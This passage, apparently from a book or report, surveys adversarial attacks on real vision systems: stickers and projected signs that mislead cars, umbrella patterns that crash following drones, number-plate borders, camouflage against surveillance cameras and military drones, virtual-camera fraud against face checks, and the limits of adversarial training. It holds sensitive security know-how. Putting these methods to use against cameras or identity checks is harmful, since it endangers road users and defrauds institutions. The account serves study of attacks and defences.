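The researchers found that the low success rate may be due to how most of the cars handle a sign once they have seen it. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, removed the sign, waited up to a minute and then drove past the place where it had stood. In every run, cars 2, 3 and 4 behaved as if the sign were still there. Ordinary object tracking, which links detections from one frame to the next, typically keeps a lost object for less than three seconds. These cars apparently store the sign with its position and delete it only after passing that position, which Wang and colleagues call spatial memorization.

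Such a memory makes signs harder to hide and easier to fake. Let m be the number of separate chances that a car has to store a sign, and let x be an attack's success rate at each chance. If one detection is enough to set the memory, a hiding attack has to succeed every time, while a false sign has to appear only once:

hiding succeeds with probability xᵐ,

a false sign succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ.

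If a sign is in view for 30 frames and the frames are independent, an attack that hides it in 90% of frames has about a 4% chance (0.9³⁰) of hiding it for the whole approach. An attack that makes a false sign appear in 10% of frames has about a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of making it appear at least once, even though its success rate per frame is one-ninth that of the hiding attack.

However, real frames from one approach are not independent. If the 30 frames amount to only three independent chances, the hiding attack succeeds in 73% of approaches and the false sign in 27%.

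The rule for storing a sign in memory also matters. If a car stored a sign only after detecting it in three frames in a row, the results of the example with 30 independent frames would reverse, with the false sign succeeding in about 2.5% of approaches and the hiding attack in about 97.5%. The experiment with the parked cars can't distinguish these rules, because even its shortest display lasted one second, or at least 20 frames for a typical car camera. Like the predator, a manufacturer choosing between them has to decide which error would do more harm, in this case missing a stop sign or detecting an imaginary one.

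Wang and colleagues assume in their calculations that a car has two to five chances to store a sign, because a sign is usually in view for at least two to five seconds and can be stored in one. If an attack has a 50% success rate at each chance, then over two chances it succeeds 75% of the time at making a false sign appear and 25% of the time at hiding a real one, a gap of 50 percentage points. Over five chances, the rates are 96.9% and 3.1%, a gap of 93.8 points.

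They also photographed printed attacks outdoors at distances of up to 30 metres, scored them on public networks and calculated how a memory would change the results. The white-box columns below show results on the network each attack was designed for, and the transfer columns show the average across six other networks.

| Attack | White-box, single frames | White-box, whole approach | Transfer, single frames | Transfer, whole approach |
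|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| Zhao | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| Jia | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

The white-box Eykholt attack shows that the losses come at close range. It hid the sign in every frame from 25 to 30 metres away but in only 10% of frames from 5 to 10 metres, where a car that remembers signs would store it. The attack's success rate against such a car depends on how long a sign must be visible before the car stores it, which nobody outside the companies knows. The researchers averaged over required times from 0.05 seconds to one second and speeds from 25 to 35 miles per hour. At 30 miles per hour, their formula gives a success rate of about 15% if the sign must be visible for one second and 2% if it must be visible for half a second.

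The memory helps an attacker who uses false signs. Zhao's method of faking a stop sign transferred to other networks with a calculated success rate of 64.2% per approach, five times the rate for hiding a real one. A refinement meant to make false signs work at more distances raised an attack's success in single frames from under 70% to over 80%, but raised its calculated success over a whole approach only from 98.2% to 100%. Wang's team did not try false signs on the four cars, so these calculated rates still need to be tested on the road.

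The memory explanation fits the cars' results only partly. Car 1 has no such memory, yet it resisted all six attacks, and the only car that the attacks fooled does have one. Some of Car 1's resistance may come from the scoring, since an attack would presumably count as a failure if the sign appeared on the display even briefly before the car passed it. But every combination that succeeded did so all three times. If chance within each approach decided the outcome, some combinations should have worked only once or twice. Whether an attack suits a particular car's network therefore seems to matter at least as much as the memory. Wang and colleagues call the memory only one potential major factor and can't explain why Car 2's stop-sign function was so vulnerable. Maps are an unlikely cause of the failures, because no map shows a temporary sign on a roof.

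A weeder that photographs each plant several times would raise the same issue. Suppose the classifier mistakes a ryegrass plant for wheat in 30% of photographs, and the machine takes three independent photographs. The plant survives about 3% of the time if one "weed" label is enough to trigger the sprayer, but about 66% of the time if one "wheat" label is enough to prevent spraying. Two machines with identical classifiers could therefore select for mimicry at very different rates.

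### Earlier demonstrations on cars

Security researchers had fooled individual cars several years before. For *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), Keen Security Lab, a team at the Chinese technology company Tencent, worked on a Tesla Model S 75 with Autopilot hardware 2.5 and software version 2018.6.1. The team designed its attacks after breaking into the car's driving computer and analysing its vision software. Someone using the finished attacks on the wipers and lane detection wouldn't need to break into the target car.

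Most cars that start their wipers automatically use an optical rain sensor. The Tesla tested instead used a fisheye camera and a network that estimates, from 0 to 1, how likely the windscreen is to be wet. An image on a television in front of the windscreen made the wipers start. In a more serious test, stickers on the road led the car into the oncoming lane.

Tesla replied that drivers would not encounter a television in front of the windscreen and that the automatic wipers were still a beta feature. About the stickers, it said that a driver can override Autopilot at any time and should always be ready to do so. In the replies that Tencent Keen Security Lab published, Tesla did not mention changing the software. Tesla had already fixed the main flaw behind a third demonstration, in which the team steered the car with a gamepad, but that was ordinary hacking and did not deceive a camera.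 In *Too Good to Be Safe*, Jing, Tang and colleagues later reported more experiments on a Model S, in which inconspicuous marks made the car detect a lane that did not exist and misled its automatic steering.

McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes a black-box attack on a 2016 Tesla Model S and a 2016 Model X. Both had Tesla's first Autopilot hardware and a Mobileye camera system with the EyeQ3 chip. The security company's researchers first used a webcam and their own classifier to reproduce published attacks, then tried the resulting stickers on the cars. Four stickers made the car read a 35 mph sign as 85. The car still read 85 when the researchers had reduced the stickers to a single piece of black tape, about two inches long, that extended the middle bar of the 3.

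The researchers then drove one of these cars with its cruise control set to match the speed signs it read. The car began to accelerate towards 85 mph, and the driver braked well before it reached that speed. The attack seemed to work only with the first version of the feature, and only when the driver switched it on with a double tap of the lever. McAfee called the work "highly academic at this time" and did not think it posed an imminent danger on the road.

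Mobileye said that people could also misread the altered sign, according to Claims Journal's *Electrical Tape on Sign Tricked a Tesla Into Speeding in a Test* (2020). If drivers are the standard and most of them would also read 85, the sign is misleading rather than an adversarial example. McAfee reports that many people who saw the sign did not notice the alteration, but this does not show which number they read. Asking drivers to read the sign at normal speed would settle this.

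Both companies thanked McAfee for the findings, but neither planned to fix the existing cameras. Mobileye said that its newer versions dealt with the problem, and in what McAfee describes as very limited testing, the tape did not appear to fool a 2020 car with the latest camera. Tesla had stopped using Mobileye's cameras in 2016, and its newest cars in 2020 did not seem to read speed limit signs. By 2023 Tesla's newest cars did read them, so McAfee's result is weak evidence about how a recent Tesla would respond to the tape.

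A false sign has also fooled a Mobileye product. Cyber@BGU's *Signs from above* describes a test in which a drone projected a speed limit sign onto a building beside a university street. When a Renault Captur with a Mobileye 630 Pro drove past, the device reported to the driver that the limit had risen from 30 to 90 kilometres per hour. The device can't steer, brake or accelerate, so the mistake did not change the car's speed.

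### Flashing lights and driver-assistance cameras

A product's camera and its classifier can fail separately, and a test of one may not apply to the other. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) recorded a car with flashing emergency lights through the cameras of seven commercial driver-assistance systems, including a 2023 Tesla Model 3. They could not access Tesla's detector, so they ran four public detectors on the recordings.

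In a 30-second recording from the Tesla's camera, the emergency lights on a white Honda Civic were off for the first half and on for the second. With the lights off, the detectors recognised the car with confidence that stayed above 0.9. With them on, the confidence of three of the detectors fluctuated and at times fell below 0.4. In one pair of frames, a detector's confidence dropped from 0.98 to 0.03. The flare changed the range of brightness across the whole car in time with the flashes, and the effect was strongest in the dark. Adding an object tracker did not solve the problem.

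These results are good evidence that real driver-assistance cameras record enough flare to disrupt common detectors. They are much weaker evidence about any maker's product, because a maker such as Tesla may have trained its own network on such scenes. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They reported the results to the makers and to the US road safety agency NHTSA, which replied that it knew of some driver-assistance systems that had not responded properly to flashing emergency lights. Tesla said that it appreciated the information but that its bug bounty programme did not cover adversarial changes to a car's surroundings.

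Nobody designed emergency lights to fool a camera, although someone could use them to cause a crash deliberately.

### Drones that follow a person

Camera drones that follow a chosen person draw a box around the person and move forwards or backwards to keep the box the same size. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) printed a pattern on an umbrella that makes the drone shrink the box to a small part of the umbrella. The drone reacts as if the person had moved away and flies closer.

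The size of an object in a picture is inversely proportional to its distance, so a drone that starts at distance d₀ and whose box shrinks to a fraction r of its proper size comes to rest at about

d = r × d₀.

If the drone starts 12 metres away, shrinking the box to half its size brings the drone to 6 metres. The box would have to shrink to about 4% of its size to bring the drone to half a metre. From 2 metres, shrinking it to a quarter is enough to bring the drone within half a metre.

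Xie and colleagues first tested umbrellas designed with full access to public tracking networks. For safety, a person carried the researchers' own drone towards the umbrella instead of flying it. Umbrellas whose pattern drew the tracker's bounding box to one fixed area never brought the drone within half a metre. Umbrellas designed to keep shrinking the box as the drone approached brought the drone within that distance every time, from seven starting distances between 6 and 12 metres.

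They then flew three commercial drones, ten times each, without access to the software. Starting 12 metres away, the DJI Mini 4 Pro came within 9 metres, close enough for a net gun, in six flights and within 6 metres in three. It never came within half a metre. Two smaller drones, which follow people from about 2 metres by default, did worse. The DJI Neo crashed in six flights and the HoverAir X1 in eight. Ten flights each are too few to rank these two, since the true crash rates could be about 26% to 88% for the Neo and 44% to 97% for the HoverAir.

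Only one of the umbrellas worked on the commercial drones, which is some evidence that the pattern matters and not just the umbrella. A screen recording from the Mini 4 Pro's controller is more direct evidence. It shows the box closing on a small part of the umbrella just before the drone descends towards it. The successful pattern includes a shape like a human figure, and it had also transferred best between public trackers, although at only 18.2%. The drones may have followed that shape as a smaller person, which would make the pattern closer to mimicry than the ones that failed.

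A correct detection of a road sign, once stored, can protect a car from later mistakes. A following drone has no such protection, because each mistake brings it closer and makes the pattern larger and sharper in its camera image. Xie and colleagues suspect that the two small drones lack checks that the Mini 4 Pro makes on what it is tracking. They told both manufacturers about the flaw before publication but report no reply from either.

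### Number-plate readers and surveillance cameras

Tests on surveillance products are harder to interpret because the most careful recent experiment avoided commercial systems, and the best-known demonstration on one has few published details. In *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates*, Kalidasu and Ganapathy (2026) printed a patterned border that sits behind a number plate without covering any of it, which they argue makes it legal in Texas. They designed it for one car, one plate and one open-source reader, fast-alpr, with full access to the reader's weights. Commercial AI coding assistants wrote all the code, and the attack cost less than $100.

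In full sunlight, the border cut correct readings by 60% in photographs taken from up to 50 feet away. Across all the physical tests, it cut them by 49.2%. A second border, meant to make the plate reader report a particular wrong plate, succeeded in 13.8% of photographs, even though the wrong plate differed from the real one by only two characters.

At night with a camera flash, the first border increased correct readings by 35% instead of reducing them. A number plate reflects light back to its source, so the flash made the characters stand out, and the border may have helped the plate reader find the plate. A commercial reader with its own lamp would work in conditions closer to these than to full sunlight.

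The physical tests used a bare plate for comparison, so any large printed border might have produced part of the effect. In digital tests, borders designed without one of the two main training steps let through about twice as many correct readings, which suggests that the pattern itself matters. Kalidasu and Ganapathy chose not to try the attack on commercial readers, to avoid enabling real harm.

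Cybersecurity professional Bill Swearingen and the YouTube channel Donut Media tested a computer-generated pattern at the Def Con security conference in Las Vegas in August 2026. They covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris with the pattern and drove it past a camera from the surveillance company Flock, TechSpot reports. The camera recorded the car, but its software logged nothing, according to Bitdefender. Swearingen's system had found the pattern by testing designs against detection software and adjusting them over 31 million attempts.

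The demonstration involved one car and one camera, and its value depends on how reliably that camera logs ordinary cars in the same place. Driving the same Yaris past it repeatedly, with and without the pattern, would provide a comparison. Swearingen told reporters that the test had proved the pattern effective. He also has a Kickstarter campaign that shows a T-shirt with such patterns. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* notes that his material contains little about how or why they work. Without those details, other researchers can't tell whether the pattern exploits a weakness common to many detectors or one that Flock could remove in its next update.

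## Reports of deception outside tests

Fraudsters who get past face checks and armies that hide their trucks from drones would rather keep quiet about it, so most of the evidence about them comes from the people they tried to deceive, from security companies and from the other side in a war. Bill Swearingen, by contrast, had good reason to publicise the patterned Toyota that got past a surveillance camera at Def Con.

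A claim counts as documented if a photograph, a log, a court case or the deceiver's own account supports it. It is plausible if it fits the circumstances but nobody has shown it directly, and alleged if its only source is an interested party. The same event can get different grades for what happened, whom the deceiver meant to fool and whether the deception worked.

### Stripes, tyres and decoys in Ukraine

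Four Russian measures from the war in Ukraine show how far the grades can diverge.

| Measure | Did it happen? | Was a machine the intended dupe? | Did it work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped paint on trucks (2026) | Documented | Plausible | Unknown |
| Tyres on parked bombers (2023) | Documented | Plausible | Unknown |
| Mannequins posed as air-defence teams (2026) | Documented | Alleged | Unknown |
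| Dummy launcher near hidden real ones (2026) | Documented | Probably a person | Ukrainians recognised it |

Photographs of Russian army trucks with white stripes painted over their dark green began to appear online in late May 2026. *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes two patterns, zebra-like stripes and leaf-like swirls, both of which extend over the wheels. The British navy introduced similar paint in 1917 so that a submarine officer at a periscope would misjudge a ship's range and course. But stripes make a truck more noticeable to people than plain green does, so they make sense mainly if the army expects machines to do the searching. Ukraine increasingly uses drones that can recognise vehicles by themselves. *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in 'zebra' camouflage* (Modern Ghana, 2026) quotes a caption in which a Russian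 military blogger gives the same explanation.

Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas, says in Radionavigation Lab's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) that the painted trucks look unlike the pictures a classifier was trained on. The army is thus creating a distribution shift on purpose. Humphreys expects any one pattern to work only briefly, until somebody retrains the classifier on thousands of pictures of painted vehicles. Newdick points out that drones could even learn to look for the stripes, because nothing else on the battlefield has them. A Batesian mimic is safer from this response, because a predator that attacked everything with the mimic's markings would also attack the defended species.

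Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, said that the stripes would not prevent his unit from destroying the trucks, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia's "Zebra" Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026). He has an obvious interest in saying so and gave no figures. He may be right, since people can recognise a striped truck and remote operators were still flying the battlefield drones in July 2026, according to Radionavigation Lab's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026). The paint might still help if it stops the software from drawing an operator's attention to the truck. Testing this would require comparing how often drones find striped and plain trucks on the same roads, and both armies have reason to keep such figures secret.

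In an earlier case, satellite pictures from August 2023 show tyres on the wings and fuselage of a bomber at Russia's Engels air base. Some missiles find their target by comparing a camera's view with a stored picture, and the tyres would spoil the match. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that many computer-vision programs have difficulty recognising a plane from above once it has tyres on its wings. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* treats this statement as confirmation that Russia meant the tyres to confuse such missiles. Moore's statement is an informed opinion from outside Russia, but it does not show that any missile missed. An earlier War Zone article, *Russia Really Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Attack*, described the tyres' effectiveness as unknown.

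It is harder to tell from a decoy whether it is meant to fool a person or a classifier. Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (2026) reports false air-defence positions with mannequins along roads in occupied territory. The Ukrainian news agency UNN claims in *росіяни почали розставляти манекени солдатів на ТОТ, щоб обдурити українські дрони* (2026) that the mannequins are there to distract drones with machine vision. But a mannequin could equally fool a person watching a drone's video, whereas stripes would hinder a classifier much more than a person. The dummy launcher was more likely meant to fool a person. Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance (Video)* says that Ukrainian drone operators came across it in plain view near much better hidden equipment.

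Deceivers rarely say whom they were trying to fool. In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, Maurin (2026) describes making a fake radio call from a command post in Pokrovsk in January 2025, knowing that Russian forces were listening. This account makes clear that the call was meant to fool Russian forces, but the deception did not involve cameras.

Even a crude decoy can be worth building, because it can draw an attack from an operator who thinks it is probably fake. Under the rule for spraying weeds, an attack is worthwhile if the probability q that the target is real exceeds c / (b + c). If destroying a real launcher (b) is worth 19 times as much as the drone wasted on a false one (c), the threshold is 5%, so an operator who thinks a launcher is 90% likely to be a dummy should still attack it. A shortage of drones would raise the threshold, because each drone could be used on another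 target. Poor mimics of wasps benefit from the opposite imbalance, because predators hold back when they could lose a lot by attacking a real wasp.

### Fraud against face checks

Deception is better documented in fraud than in war, because banks and governments eventually notice missing money. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, publishes *ATLAS* (2020), a collection of attacks on AI systems. The July 2026 release contains 68 cases, of which it classes 50 as exercises, mostly researchers' demonstrations, and 18 as incidents. Four of the incidents involve deceiving a program that checks images, and three of those concern faces.

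The best documented of the three cases involved ID.me, an American company that verifies people online by comparing a selfie with the photograph on an identity document. Between October 2020 and December 2021, a man filed at least 180 false unemployment claims in California using other people's identities. He obtained forged driving licences that combined their details with photographs of himself in wigs, then wore the matching wig for each selfie. The state approved dozens of the claims and paid him at least $3.4 million. In May 2023 a court sentenced him to six years and nine months in prison for this and another fraud.

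Both pictures in this case showed the same man, so a face recognition program that reported a match was correct and had not been fooled by a disguise. The failure was accepting the forged licence. The wigs may have helped to stop anyone noticing that so many claimants had the same face.

Two people in China deceived a face check more directly. According to MITRE, they bought personal details and high-definition face photographs on an online black market, then used software to turn the photographs into videos of blinking faces. They installed a virtual camera app on modified phones so that the Shanghai tax office's face recognition service received the video instead of a live picture. They registered accounts in the victims' names, issued invoices from a shell company and collected $77 million in a scheme that began in 2018. The steps are specific enough to count as documented, although the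 report came from the payments company Ant Group and the public record is thinner than for the California case. A person might also have accepted the video, which would make it a convincing forgery rather than an adversarial example.

The evidence for the third case is weaker. In October 2024, researchers at the security company Cato Networks reported that criminals could buy ProKYC, a tool that makes false identity documents and synthetic selfie videos for opening accounts at cryptocurrency exchanges. MITRE calls this an incident, but describes how a criminal could use the tool rather than a particular fraud. Successful use is plausible, but only the sale is documented. In a separate exercise, staff at iProov, which sells face verification, used face-swapped video to get past a mobile service, even when it checked for a live person.

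None of the three frauds used a mask or a printed pattern like the glasses in Sharif's experiment. Two of the methods bypass the camera and feed an image directly into the system, so the attacker avoids the problems that printing, lighting and viewing angle cause in a physical attack.

### Cones on driverless cars

In 2023 protesters in San Francisco stopped driverless taxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, a simpler method than the stickers and projected signs researchers have used. The taxis stayed where they were until someone removed the cone. The interference is documented, but it probably didn't deceive a classifier, because there really was a cone in front of the sensors and the designers intended the cars to stop for obstructions. The protesters exploited that response, much as someone can exploit a robot with a written instruction that it reads correctly.

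ATLAS lists no incident in which someone altered a road sign to mislead a car in traffic. This is weak evidence that none has occurred, since the police would probably record a crash at a defaced sign as an ordinary crash, and nobody would learn how the car's classifier had labeled the sign unless the manufacturer examined the car's data. Such attacks may still be rare, because a person who wants to cause a crash can remove a stop sign, which works on every make of car and on human drivers too.

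### The Marines and the cardboard box

The most popular story of a machine fooled by a disguise comes from a trial. Paul Scharre tells it in his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, and it spread after Shashank Joshi, defence editor of *The Economist*, posted an excerpt. Hauptman (2023), in *Marines Outwitted an AI Security Camera by Hiding in a Cardboard Box*, traces the machine to Squad X, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA.

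DARPA's team spent six days training the system with a group of Marines, according to Business Insider. The Marines then had a day to try to approach it unseen. HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick* summarises an excerpt in which someone called Phil tells the story. The system, which had learned to detect people walking, stood in the middle of a roundabout. Two of the eight Marines somersaulted for 300 metres, and two more hid under a cardboard box, giggling audibly. Others used trees as cover or disguise.

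DARPA's *With Squad X, Dismounted Units Partner with AI to Dominate Battlespace* (2019) confirms that the programme held field tests with Marines. This makes the story more credible but isn't evidence for the box. The many retellings all come from one passage in one book, so they count as a single report. The story is plausible as an account of a trial, but it gives no success rate and no control, such as the same Marines walking up normally on the same day. The system was also experimental, and the exercise was presumably meant to find its weaknesses.

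If the account is accurate, the disguises worked because the system depended on a few features, perhaps an upright body and a walking gait. Evolved mimicry often succeeds for a similar reason, as with the chicks that were wary mainly of wasp-like colours. In both cases, a coarse change is enough if it affects the features the viewer relies on.

A hoverfly has to look like a wasp, because a predator will eat an insect that merely looks odd, whereas a somersaulting Marine only has to stop looking like a walking person. Avoiding recognition is generally easier than imitating something specific. Thys and colleagues, for example, found that their patches were better at hiding people from a detector than at changing the label. The cardboard box is closer to masquerade, since a guard might ignore a box that stayed still. Striped trucks, like the somersaulting Marines, only have to avoid being recognized,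 while decoy launchers have to resemble real launchers, much as hoverflies have to resemble wasps.

The disguise that works depends on how the system treats things it doesn't recognise. A detector that raises an alarm only when it recognises a person misses a person doing somersaults. An alarm for any moving object would catch all eight Marines, but it would also go off for passing dogs. The same choice affects which weeds a weeding machine spares.

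### Do attackers compute gradients?

Most laboratory attacks calculate how each small change to a picture would affect the classifier. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that actual attackers seldom do this, because simple tactics need fewer resources and work well enough. The idea came from a July 2022 research seminar where people from industry remarked that real attackers guess.

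Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradients. They also obtained data from a security company's detector of phishing pages, which imitate a bank or shop in order to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 phishing pages and passed them to experts. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. Among the rest, some used tricks that security staff had known for decades. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* comes with screenshots of 100 such evasive pages.

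According to MITRE's summary of the same case, attackers had altered the logos of well-known brands by hand, which got their pages past the image classifier meant to detect brand imitations. These logos meet the strict definition of an adversarial example, because the attackers needed people to recognise the brand and the classifier to miss it. Other parts of the deployed system still flagged the pages.

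However, the sample could miss the most successful attacks, because it contains pages that left the detector uncertain, and an attacker with a good gradient method would aim for pages that the detector passes with confidence. Also, no one can reliably tell from a finished logo how its maker designed it. Even if the 100 pages were a random sample and none involved gradients, gradient methods could still account for about 3% of pages, since a sample of 100 would then miss them about one time in 20 (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

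The economic argument is stronger. A team at Facebook, one of the companies that contributed case studies, filters spam through several layers, each combining machine learning with other techniques. The first layers are meant to block large-scale attempts, and the final verdict is delayed, so an attacker who sends thousands of slightly different messages learns little from the response. A message has to get past every layer, so fooling one classifier perfectly may achieve nothing.

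Apruzzese and colleagues also studied a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past detectors they could not inspect, using as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and were the last to submit, while the third-placed team needed 608 and was the first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Researchers commonly count queries, which leaves out the time people spend. But because the contest withheld the detectors' inner workings, its results don't show what attackers would do with that information.

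Of 1,549 papers at four leading academic security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 88 dealt with attacks on machine learning or defences against them. Only three of the 88 stated a cost in money, and none counted the human effort.

Later evidence agrees with the argument but adds less than it seems to. *ATLAS* now covers cases up to 2026, and none of its 18 incident summaries describes an attacker computing gradients. Its phishing case comes from Apruzzese and colleagues themselves, so only the three face cases are new evidence about images. The AI Incident Database has since added an entry on ProKYC, but according to its title, the tool only "allegedly" facilitates fraud. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) and *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeat the conclusion, but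 both cite the original paper instead of reporting a new search, and both concern network traffic rather than images.

Attacks also seem to have become easier to design since 2022. AI coding assistants wrote the software for Kalidasu and Ganapathy's cheap number-plate border, and Swearingen's system tested millions of designs. Both were demonstrations, but they suggest that an attacker no longer needs much expertise to do more than guess. Apruzzese and colleagues ended their 2023 presentation by asking again whether real attackers compute gradients, and answered, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

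### Why nobody can calculate a rate from these reports

A successful deception often looks like an ordinary event. The man with the wigs, for example, kept filing claims for about 14 months. If a drone destroys a convincing dummy, its operator may report a destroyed launcher, so failed decoys are overrepresented in the news. A truck that a drone overlooked doesn't appear in the drone's records.

Those who notice a deception may not report it. A company that sells face verification has little to gain from announcing that a wig and a forged licence fooled its system, and an army won't tell the enemy which paint works. All four image incidents in ATLAS came from companies, and some of those companies sell protection against the attacks they describe, which gives them a reason to publicise some cases and play down others.

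Suppose that n deceptions succeed, that someone notices a share d of them, and that a share r of those become public. The number on record is then

n × d × r.

Ten public cases could mean 40 successful deceptions if people notice half of them and publish half of what they notice, or 5,000 if people notice 2% and publish 10% of those. Nobody knows either rate for any of the systems described here, and both probably differ greatly between a bank, which audits its accounts, and a surveillance camera, whose operators may never learn that it missed someone.

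Even a complete list of successes would not give a success rate, because that also requires the number of attempts. The number is partly known for the California fraud, at least 180 claims, but only because investigators reconstructed one man's activities. Deceptions can also be overcounted. Several articles can repeat one anecdote, a warring party can attribute a clever motive to the use of a mannequin, and a collection of incidents can include a tool that was only offered for sale.

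A company could get a better estimate from its own logs by having experts check a random sample of all decisions, including those the classifier made with high confidence. With 1,000 checks a month, the experts would find a deception that occurs in one case in 500 about twice a month. They would almost certainly miss one that occurs in one case in a million, even if it cost the company more than all the others combined.

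## Trials of defences

A defence usually has some drawback on every picture, but it helps only with pictures designed to deceive. Tests can measure the drawback, but nobody knows how common such pictures are, so the maker of a classifier has to weigh it against a benefit of unknown size.

### Adversarial training

Researchers have tested adversarial training more thoroughly than any other defence. It trains a network on attacked pictures. Let θ be the network's weights and f the network, with the other symbols as in the attacker's problem. Training then looks for the weights that

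minimise over θ the average of [maximum over δ in S of L(f(x + δ; θ), y)],

where the average runs over the training pictures x and their labels y. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem. The outer minimum is ordinary training, carried out on whatever the attack finds.

Solving the inner problem exactly would take far too long, so programmers approximate it. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) gave each picture a small random change and then made ten small gradient-based changes to it, limiting the total change in any pixel value to eight brightness steps. They then updated the weights to reduce the loss on the altered pictures, and used the new weights to attack the next batch. Each round of this training takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

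The standard benchmark is CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, and the standard test is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones, because papers on robust networks seldom report how much accuracy is lost on untouched pictures. The most robust network on CIFAR-10 correctly labels 93.6% of untouched pictures and 75.28% of attacked ones. The best ordinary network correctly labels 99.5% of untouched pictures, so even the most robust network is 5.9 percentage points less accurate on them. Across 98 defended networks on the same test, the average gap was 12 points, or 7.6 points against ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. Results are worse on ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Defended networks there averaged 73% on untouched pictures and 47% on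 attacked ones, although the attacker could make changes only half as large.

The gain is still large, because ordinary networks lose most of their accuracy under such attacks. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik, 2019) reports that a face recognition network's accuracy fell from 98.9% to zero when attacks could change brightness by up to eight steps.

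Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how many pictures are attacks. If an ordinary network gets every attacked picture wrong, the best defended network makes fewer mistakes overall when the share a of attacked pictures satisfies

a × 75.28 > (1 − a) × 5.9,

which means a share above about 7%. If attackers have altered only one picture in 1,000, a mistake on an attacked picture has to be about 78 times as harmful as an ordinary one before the defence pays. That could well be true of a face check at a bank. It is harder to believe of a camera that counts pollinators.

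More computing power would raise accuracy under attack slowly. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes, fitted curves to the results, and predicted that this accuracy would level off near 90%. They estimated that reaching that level with 2024 methods would take 25,000 leading chips about 3,000 years.

### Attacks that the training left out

A network learns to resist the kinds of change used in its training, but an attacker can make others. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) found in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* that the defences of the time gave little protection against kinds of attack that the networks had not been trained on. *MultiRobustBench* (2023) tested 16 defended networks against 180 attacks, using nine types of attack, such as distortions of shape and colour, at 20 strengths each. The networks had improved on average, but every one of them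 did worse than random guessing against the attack that affected it most.

Defended networks show the same weakness against printed objects. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik took networks trained against faint changes to images and tested them on simulated versions of the patterned glasses and stop-sign stickers from earlier experiments. Against strong versions of the glasses, the best of these networks recognised under 40% of faces, and it had also become poor at recognising faces without them. Against strong stickers, the best identified fewer than half the stop signs correctly.

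The researchers then changed the attack used in training to resemble a sticker. Their program slid a plain grey rectangle, covering about 5% of a sign, over each picture to find where it did the most damage. It then filled the rectangle with the most harmful pattern it could compute, and the network trained on the result. The new network classified over 90% of stop signs with stickers correctly, although it had never trained on stickers of that shape. On signs without stickers, it classified every stop sign correctly and about 95% of signs of all kinds, compared with 98.7% for the original network. The tests used digital pictures of only 40 stop signs, but a printed sticker would face extra obstacles, so the real attack should be no easier.

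For weeds, S has to contain the changes a plant can make. Training against faint noise would do little to help a classifier recognise ryegrass with narrower leaves or a more upright habit. Training on pictures of the most wheat-like ryegrass would be more useful, and the plants that Coleman bred to resemble wheat are an obvious source.

Adversarial training can also make other classifiers easier to attack. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) trained 36 networks and found that attacks built on the adversarially trained ones transferred better to other networks. A company that publishes a robust network may therefore help attackers fool its competitors' classifiers.

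### Attackers who know the defence

Most attacks follow the network's gradient to find images that fool it. A defence can pass a standard test by making the gradient useless, even if slightly altered images that fool the network still exist. Researchers call this gradient masking. An attacker who knows how the defence works can get around it, so a fair test has to include such an attacker.

Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence called "ensemble everything everywhere" in 2024. They fed the network several copies of each picture at different resolutions, with random noise added. They attached extra classifiers to the network's inner layers and combined all the answers with a rule that stops any one layer or class from dominating. The defence needed no adversarial training and kept high accuracy on untouched pictures.

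In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the defence from its published code and attacked it using more and more knowledge of how it works. The table shows the share of 100 pictures that the network still labelled correctly. CIFAR-100 is a similar collection with 100 classes.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
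| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack, the standard test | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Gradient attack with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, built on a copy that simply averages the answers | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Also averaging the gradient over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Still more steps and other refinements | 11.3% | 13.8% |

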